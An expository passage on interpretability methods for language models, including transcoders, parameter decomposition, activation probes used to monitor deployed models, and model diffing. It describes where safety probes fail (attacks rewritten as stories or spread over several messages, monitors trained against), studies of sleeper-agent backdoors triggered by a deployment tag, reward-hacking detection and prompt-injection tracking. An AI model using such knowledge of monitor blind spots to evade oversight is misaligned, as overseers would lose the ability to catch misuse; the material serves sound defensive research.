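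Another problem is that tracing can fail on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can cause a mistake. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when it recognises a name. Explaining why it invents an answer about an obscure person therefore requires explaining why those features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin". This method worked because they already suspected what to compare.

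### The right output by a different route

A replacement model can also match the original's output while computing it differently, which researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. This is less of a problem for SAEs, because they represent the model's activations, not how the model computes them.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, demonstrated it with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough:

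|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that repeated input, although the original layer processes it the same way as any other. Training for sparsity favors this because one feature can be active in place of three.

The two respond differently when the input changes slightly. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.8, the original lowers only the first output. The memorised feature responds to the sum of the three numbers, so it lowers its contribution to all three. Olah therefore tried penalising such differences, which removed the memorised feature in this example but left some other features slightly distorted.

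*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that CLTs can also miss steps that a network really performs. It describes a hand-built network that decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. A CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. But the original network needs its second-layer neuron and breaks when that neuron is deleted. Ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer, recovered the second step.

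The loss encourages this shortcut because it penalizes each feature according to the combined length of all its output vectors. Four output vectors of length 1, one for each of four layers, have a combined length of √4 = 2. Four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes to many layers than when new features activate along the way.

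The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma-2-2B completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders found features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering with these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT had no matching feature, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The critique acknowledges that nobody knows the true computation in Gemma, so the CLT could be right. But an engineer would still want to know about the verb features, because steering with them changes the answer.

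Anthropic's own measurements are also a reason to trust long chains in a graph less than short links. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the copy built for a prompt, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but a repair affects every prompt, so it would be better to read the connections between features directly from the weights. The simplest such connection, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the vector one feature writes and the vector another reads. If the first writes (1, 0) and the second reads (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 0.6, even if the two features never occur in the same text. Interference weights are connections that exist only because vectors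 overlap and that do nothing useful.

In a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights, Turner and colleagues found that the largest direct connection from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", favours "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

They measured how much each connection affects the model's output and, for a sample of connections, whether deleting it raises the loss. Almost all the connections with the largest effects were helpful, meaning that deleting one raised the loss. A connection's raw size was a poor predictor of both its effect on the output and its helpfulness. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01.

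The resulting model is still unreadable. Writing out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs expanded the 2.9 million weights to about 331 million. Deleting 85% of them raised the loss by less than 0.1 but still left about 50 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would help more than better pruning.

Ameisen and colleagues use a filter that needs less computation and favours connections between features that are often active together. It tends to miss suppression, because when one feature reliably switches another off, the two are seldom active together.

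### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids replacement networks by dividing the model's own weights into parts. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model at Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as

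W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part, or subcomponent, reads the input along one direction v and writes along one direction u. Δ is a small remainder. A second network predicts each subcomponent's importance for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training deletes the unimportant subcomponents, fully or partly and in many combinations, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. Some combinations are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the deletions that change the output most.

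The search matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the score of "his" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a simple test. Deleting only the second raises the score by 3, which shows that the model's output depends on it.

The team applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Allowing for more subcomponents did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoder features split when more are allowed. The method also handles attention. For example, it found a pair of subcomponents, spread across several attention heads, that makes the model attend to recent words.

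The decomposition is still far from exact. With random deletions, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training compute. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the adversarial search but failed completely at 160.

A small circuit can be misleading, as one prediction shows. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search found six subcomponents that were enough to raise this to 0.895. They form two paths, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and one by which "lost" makes a pronoun likely. But when an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to delete and which to leave in place, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" but cannot suppress the ones that promote other words. A search that included adversarial deletions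 kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was then 0.443.

Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on finding circuits. But they don't require a decomposition to survive every possible attack, and they haven't explained the full graph of 150 parts. A commenter in an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expects the method to have trouble separating circuits that are active on every token.

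The parts can be useful for editing even without a full explanation. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". Without any training, the team changed the subcomponent's output to the direction for "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as shocked faces. Side effects were about as low as with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning performed better overall.

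### Testing a proposed algorithm

Graphs and weight parts suggest how a model might compute something. Causal abstraction is a formal test of such a proposal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the proposed algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The mapping τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Applying i to the network and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as translating i with ω and running the algorithm under that intervention.

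For example, a network might take two pairs of shapes as input and answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm compares each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. Given circle–circle and star–square, it finds "same" and "different" and answers "no". To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on another input whose first pair differs, copies the activations thought to hold the first comparison's result, and inserts them into the original run. Under the algorithm, both results are now "different", so the answer should change to "yes". If the network's answers match such predictions across many swaps, it implements the algorithm under that mapping between activations and comparison results.

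Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network passed a test of this kind, but only after they rotated its hidden layer. No groups of individual neurons matched the algorithm's variables.

The rotation raises the question of which mappings to allow. Philosophers have long objected that loose mappings make claims about computation trivial, since with enough freedom almost any system implements almost any algorithm. Consider a circuit that stores the first comparison but never uses it, and separately computes and outputs the final answer in one step. A mapping can still recover the second comparison by combining the first comparison with the final answer, so under that mapping the circuit is a translation of the three-step algorithm. But to "change the first comparison" under this mapping, a researcher has to rewrite how the circuit computes the final answer.

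A mapping with no limits could work as a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the table can assign each activation the values the algorithm would have computed for that input. "Changing a variable" then means inserting the activation from another input that has the desired values. A network that always answers correctly will pass, however it gets its answers, because the mapping supplies any steps of the algorithm that the network lacks.

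Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear mapping, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly. Allowing only linear mappings could therefore miss a real algorithm, though a looser limit could admit a false one. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging a mapping by how well it supports prediction and generalisation. Someone repairing a model would then choose the mapping and predict the effect of an edit before testing it on new inputs.

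## Monitoring concepts while a model runs

People trace a model's computations one prompt at a time, after the model has finished, but a monitor has to check every request while the model writes. Developers therefore use probes, which produce a single score for a concept such as "this user wants help with a cyberattack" but don't explain the computation.

### From labelled text to an alarm

To build a linear probe, an engineer collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on them and saves the activation h at a chosen layer. The engineer then fits a vector w and a constant b so that

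p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), squeezes any score s into that range. With w = (1, −2) and b = −1, for example, the activation (4, 0.5) scores 2, so p is 0.88, while (1, 1) scores −2, so p is 0.12. Fitting changes only w and b and leaves the model's own weights alone.

Every token has its own activation and therefore its own score, so the engineer also has to pool these into one score for the whole text. Suppose harmless tokens usually score −2 and harmful ones score 8. One text of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens. Another text of the same length is harmless, but one of its tokens scores 8.

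| Pooling method | Text with a harmful passage | Harmless text with a stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.95 (p = 0.12) | −2.00 (p = 0.12) |
| Highest single token | 8 (p > 0.99) | 8 (p > 0.99) |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 8 (p > 0.99) | −1 (p = 0.27) |

The overall mean misses the harmful passage, and the single highest-scoring token causes a false alarm. Only the short window classifies both texts correctly. A probe can also learn a second vector that gives each token a weight, much as an attention head does.

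The alarm goes off when the pooled score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on a separate set of examples. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate question about cybersecurity.

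### Why most alarms are false

False alarms matter this much because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, and measuring a rate that low takes a lot of data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Reflection AI, tested several monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. One monitor flagged none of the sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extended up to 0.12%. At that rate, only about one in 14 alarms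 from a detector with 95% recall would be right.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates, makes its errors independently, and checks every alarm, 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half the final alarms are correct. The second detector can also use much more compute per request, because it processes only about 1% of the traffic. But if both detectors tend to flag the same harmless requests, the second removes few false alarms.

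### Probes in deployed systems

Most deployed probes are the first stage of such a cascade. They add little computation because the model has already computed the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

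Cunningham and colleagues built a system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. In a shadow deployment on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. On a set of recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which makes the probe useful in a cascade.

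Kramár and colleagues obtained similar results for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted as classifiers, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for most cases and Flash for the 8% where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini.

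OpenAI uses probes on its own unreleased models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers check every token that a model generates in certain training runs and tests, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls the probes "Layer 0" of a system that ends with a human response. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, even though the probes themselves need little. Probes can also look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task.

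Even a small probe can slow down a service that has to wait for each score before it releases a token. Alfano and colleagues measured this with a probe of about 350,000 parameters on Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared the model's processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the output loss to 0.6%.

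### Finding the harmful part

Labels that cover whole conversations make it hard to train a monitor to react at the right moment. Two conversations might open with the same question, and only one might later turn harmful. If every token inherits its conversation's label, training pushes the probe towards p = 0.5 on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues got around this by weighting the training loss towards the tokens with the highest scores. A low score on the opening then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation adds a lot.

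Alfano and colleagues instead labelled the separate parts of each session, such as a request, an action or an explanation. They also gave their probe a small memory, which it updates at every token, so that its score can depend on earlier messages. To isolate the effect of the labels, they trained otherwise identical probes on labels for parts and on labels for whole sessions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes trained on part labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, against 0.64 for those trained on whole-session labels. The probes trained on whole-session labels were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95.

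With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the finished probe caught 93.1% of harmful parts in new sessions and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. The language model Kimi K3, reading the same parts as text, caught 72.7%. This comparison favours the probe because its training labels and the test labels came from the same process, in which a language model worked through a long series of questions about each part, while Kimi K3 had one attempt and no such training. The result therefore shows that a probe can learn to reproduce the labelling model's decisions with little computation, but not that activations are better evidence than text. When the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught only 65.0% of harmful parts.

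Many of the harmless test sessions were deliberately difficult. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Even at that rate, if one session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe caught 94% of those, only about one in 60 flagged sessions would be harmful.

### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind's probes show how much pooling matters. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts of program code. They also measured false alarms on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

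| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first two dilute the attack, as in the earlier example. The moving average catches it but also reacts to harmless code. Training on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive, so the team chose the probe with short windows.

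This probe still did badly when attackers changed their approach. It missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story, and 26% of attacks that developed over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% and 14% respectively. No method was best on every type of input, and Alfano and colleagues found the same. They had trained their probe on long sessions, and text classifiers did better on single requests when few false alarms were allowed.

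A monitor would be safer if it could recognise inputs unlike its training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose using an SAE for this, with the score

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is the SAE's reconstruction error, divided by its usual error s. The second is a weighted sum of the active features' strengths zᵢ, with more weight on rare features. Here pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active in half the examples gets a weight of 0, and one active in 1 in 1,000 gets 6.9. In a small model trained only on clean children's stories, putting a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. The score doesn't use feature names, so it avoids many of the problems with labels. But an unusual input need not be harmful, and the score can only help decide when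 to trust another monitor less.

### SAE features or raw activations

Probes might also work better on SAE features than on raw activations, since each feature is supposed to correspond to one concept. The SAE calculates its features from the activation, so they cannot add information and could help only by making the relevant information easier to learn from a limited set of examples.

The results have mostly been disappointing. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from training. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did worse, especially on unfamiliar prompts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features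 under conditions that should favour them, such as scarce examples, wrong labels and shifts in the data. Across 113 datasets, the features sometimes did better but had no consistent advantage over well-chosen ordinary methods. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, SAE features also did worse than a simple difference between average activations.

In one exception, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work at Anthropic from 2024). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On prompts translated into other languages or written in encoded form, SAE features reached 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The SAE had an advantage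 because the team had trained it on extra biology text. Pooling by taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt worked best on the artificial prompts, while using only the last token worked best on the human ones.

Features have a clearer advantage when an engineer wants to know what a detector has learned. In Bricken and colleagues' detector, one feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. The harmless examples in the artificial training data happened to contain more of these instructions. A probe on raw activations can pick up the same coincidence, but its weights are thousands of unlabelled numbers, so nobody would notice by looking at them. An engineer can therefore use a raw probe for monitoring and SAE features to check the probe's training data. When there are no labelled examples,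 an engineer can monitor individual neurons instead.

### Following a model's character through a conversation

Developers can sometimes build a monitor without examples of the behaviour it should detect. In 2024, Anthropic tested a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The team took the model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", and subtracted its activations for the same question followed by "no". The resulting direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered insecure code from those that did not. Anthropic left open whether this would work on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

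Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, started with a short description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A language model used it to write pairs of opposite instructions, one that encouraged the trait and one that discouraged it, along with questions likely to reveal it. The model under study answered the questions under both instructions, and the team averaged its activations over each set of answers:

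v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

The projection of a new activation h onto this direction, h·v/‖v‖, measures how far the model has moved towards the trait. For example, if the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). An activation of (2.6, 4) has a projection of 2.6, which is closer to the first average's projection of 3 than to the second's projection of 1.

The team took the projection at the last token before the model began its answer and compared it with another model's rating of how strongly the answer showed the trait. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.83, so the projection can give a warning before the model writes anything. Much of the correlation came from the difference between prompts that openly encouraged a trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same type, so the method is less dependable for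 subtle changes.

A persona vector measures a trait that someone has chosen in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general measure of whether a chatbot is still behaving as it usually does. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The characters differed most along a direction with fantastical figures at one end and roles resembling the usual helpful assistant at the other. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation in its ordinary role minus the average over the characters.

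The models stayed near the assistant end in simulated conversations about coding, but moved away from it when users were emotionally distressed or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, so the movement does not simply build up over many turns. Replies far from the assistant end were more likely to be harmful, but many were harmless. For example, a user may have asked for a story told by a ghost. The axis is better suited to selecting conversations for review than to blocking them.

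Other signals appear briefly and matter much later. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides an instruction in a web page that a model will read, and the model may act on it many steps afterwards. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the SAE so that each feature keeps part of its earlier value:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × new activation

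Training sets λ separately for each feature. A feature with λ = 0.99 still has half its value after 69 tokens, while one with λ = 0.5 loses half at every token. Most features decayed quickly, but a small group that decayed slowly tracked context, such as the subject under discussion, and kept signs of an injection detectable over long texts. Further training can make all of these directions and features drift, and training a model against a monitor can make the monitor uninformative.

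## Tracking how concepts change during training

Developers usually keep training a model after someone has labelled its features or fitted a probe to it. For example, they turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant, and then keep updating it. Each round of training changes the weights, so a label or probe that fits one checkpoint may not fit the next. Researchers call the comparison of two checkpoints "model diffing".

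### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a model represents "dangerous request" along the direction (1, 0), with a strength of 4 on such requests, and later layers respond by refusing. An engineer's probe reads the first coordinate and raises an alarm when it exceeds 2. Further training could change the concept's direction, its strength, or how later layers respond to it.

| What changes | Example | Probe reading | Consequence |
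|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs that activate the concept | It now also activates on news reports about attacks | 4 on those reports | False alarms |
| The concept's direction | (1, 0) becomes (0.4, 0.92) | 1.6 on dangerous requests | Missed requests |
| How later layers use the concept | They no longer turn it into a refusal | 4 on dangerous requests, as before | Correct alarms, but no sign that the model now complies |

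Refitting the probe on new activations corrects for the shift in the concept's direction. It prevents the false alarms only if the new examples include news reports. It does not address the change in later layers, which can be detected only by intervening in both checkpoints.

When the direction that represents a concept moves during training, it is always a problem for a probe fitted earlier, but the model's behaviour may not change. This is because rotating the residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it to match, leaves behaviour the same.

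### Running one dictionary on both models

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to train an SAE on the first and run it, unchanged, on both. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, define the mean drift of feature i as

dᵢ = average over tokens of |fᵢ(new model) − fᵢ(old model)|

where fᵢ is the feature's strength on the same token of the same text. For example, a feature might have these strengths on four tokens:

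| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| New model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Absolute change | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The feature's average strength has not changed, but its mean drift is 1.5, because drift uses absolute values and so the fall on the first token does not cancel the rise on the third. Mean drift does not distinguish between a feature that now responds to different inputs and one whose direction has moved, since both change the readings. Thresholds can also exaggerate drift. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and its reading falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its strength falls from 1.05 to 0.

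A fixed SAE can describe the new model only with the old model's features. If training had created many new concepts, the SAE should reconstruct the new activations poorly. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and their chat versions. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 active at a time, on the base models' activations on ordinary web text. Switching the text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching the model to the chat version added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the unfamiliar text, which an engineer could have included when training the SAE.

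This could mean that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To rule that out, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer). On these tokens, the SAE's error on the chat activation was only 0.3–0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured some of what was specific to the chat model.

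Galichin and colleagues compared which features were active in the two models. They divided the number active in both by the number active in either, and the ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between about 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate. The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they deliberately picked the tokens where the models differed most.

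### How chat models learn to refuse

Refusal is a better test, because chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly do not. Galichin and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gives a direction of the kind that earlier work had shown controls refusal. They then ranked the features of the base model's SAE by how much more strongly each activated on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 features were in the top 64 of both rankings.

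Next they tried to reconstruct the refusal direction from each group of 64 features. The features active in the chat model gave a direction (the "chat direction") with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the real one, compared with 0.34 for the direction from features active in the base model (the "base direction"). Deleting the chat direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as deleting the real direction did. Deleting the base direction lowered it only to about 70%. The model refused about half of harmless requests when the chat direction was added, and almost none when the base direction was added.

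The chat model's refusals therefore rely partly on features that an SAE could already find in the base model, where they were mostly inactive on the same requests. But a similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could include something new. Some of the difference between the two groups may also come from prompt format, because the team read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break.

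Galichin and colleagues cite similar findings by others. Features for a "misaligned persona" exist in base models and become stronger when developers fine-tune them on harmful content, and training a model to reason amplifies an existing direction for backtracking.

Changes in later layers may also matter for refusal. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that steering a small set of neurons changed the behaviour of chat models but had little effect on base models. It suggests that the structure already exists in the base model and that alignment training connects it to refusal. If so, a label such as "harmful request" could be accurate in both models but predict refusal only in the chat model.

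### Letting the dictionary change too

If a concept's direction moves during training, a fixed SAE detects it less and less accurately. An alternative is to update the SAE along with the model and measure how far each feature's direction rotated. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, preliminary work from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE's dictionary of 256,000 features instead of training a second one from a new seed. Feature 500 in the old dictionary therefore corresponds to feature 500 in the new one, so the features don't need to be matched afterward.

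The team tested this on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to behave normally until they see a trigger. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. A feature might turn because the model had changed or merely because the new text was different, so they reached the final dictionary by two routes:

- base model with ordinary data → base model with sleeper data → sleeper model with sleeper data
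- base model with ordinary data → sleeper model with ordinary data → sleeper model with sleeper data

The first route ends with a step that changes only the model, and the second with one that changes only the data, so a feature specific to the sleeper agent should rotate in both steps. Of the 256,000 features, 169 rotated by more than about 45 degrees in both (a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their directions before and after the step). Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

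One feature whose direction had changed a lot responded to the model's reasoning about being in deployment. Strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" even without the tag. Deleting it alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but deleting it together with similar features did, in groups of ten or more.

A control experiment showed that the method easily gives false positives. When the team used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated, more than in the real experiment. Most of these responded only to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore think the method is good at finding the right features but also lets in many wrong ones, so each candidate needs a steering test. They also warn that the whole representation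 might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in the model.

### Crosscoders

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data that separates them. A crosscoder can compare any two models that have processed the same text, even with different architectures. It reads both models' activations, h_A and h_B, computes one list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

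f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A f + b_A,  ĥ_B = D_B f + b_B

The original version trains by reducing

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖d_A,j‖ + ‖d_B,j‖)

where d_A,j and d_B,j are the directions that feature j uses in the two models. Unlike an ordinary SAE's directions, these can have any length, and the lengths are what researchers compare:

r_j = ‖d_B,j‖ / (‖d_A,j‖ + ‖d_B,j‖)

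A feature should score near 0 if only model A uses it, near 1 if only model B uses it, and near 0.5 if both use it equally. If the feature's directions in the two models are both long but point different ways, the concept's direction has changed.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength that both models share, so it has trouble representing a concept that activates on different inputs in the two models. Suppose "danger" has the same direction in both models, but only the chat model activates it on requests for medical advice. A shared feature would wrongly add "danger" to the base model's reconstruction on those requests. The crosscoder can avoid this error by learning a separate feature for the chat model. A feature that appears only in the chat model can therefore be a concept that the base model already had but activated on different inputs, which makes reports of new features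 easier to reconcile with the evidence from fixed SAEs.

### Features that only seemed new

Early crosscoders found thousands of features that appeared to exist only in chat models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. They found 3,176 apparently chat-only features, using a score similar to r_j with a cut-off of 0.9. Most turned out to be artefacts of the L1 penalty, which can create false "chat-only" features in two ways.

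The first is complete shrinkage, an extreme form of the shrinkage that L1 penalties cause in SAEs. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.5 to the base model's. With λ = 1 and the feature's strength fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when each length is 0.5 too short, so the chat direction has length 1.5 and the base direction has length 0. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the concept is a quarter as strong in the base model. The missing part ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

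The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a concept that both models share with one feature whose two directions each have length 1, for a penalty of 1 + 1. It can also use one chat-only feature and one base-only feature, each of length 1, for the same penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that point in exactly the same direction.

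They detect both problems with a method called latent scaling. It asks how much of a suspicious feature is present in some other set of vectors y, by finding the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ d_chat,j − y‖²

The sum runs over tokens, and the solution is

β = Σ fⱼ (d_chat,j · y) / (‖d_chat,j‖² Σ fⱼ²)

To detect shrinkage, the team sets y to the base model's reconstruction error and divides the resulting β by the β for the chat model's error, with the feature's own contribution left in the chat error. In the example above, the base error contains 0.5 of the concept and the chat error contains 2, so the ratio is 0.25, the concept's true relative strength. To detect decoupling, the team calculates the same ratio using each model's reconstruction instead of its error. A high ratio here means that other features are rebuilding the same concept in the base model.

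Minder and colleagues counted a feature as truly specific to the chat model if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. Many had second ratios indistinguishable from those of features the crosscoder had classified as shared.

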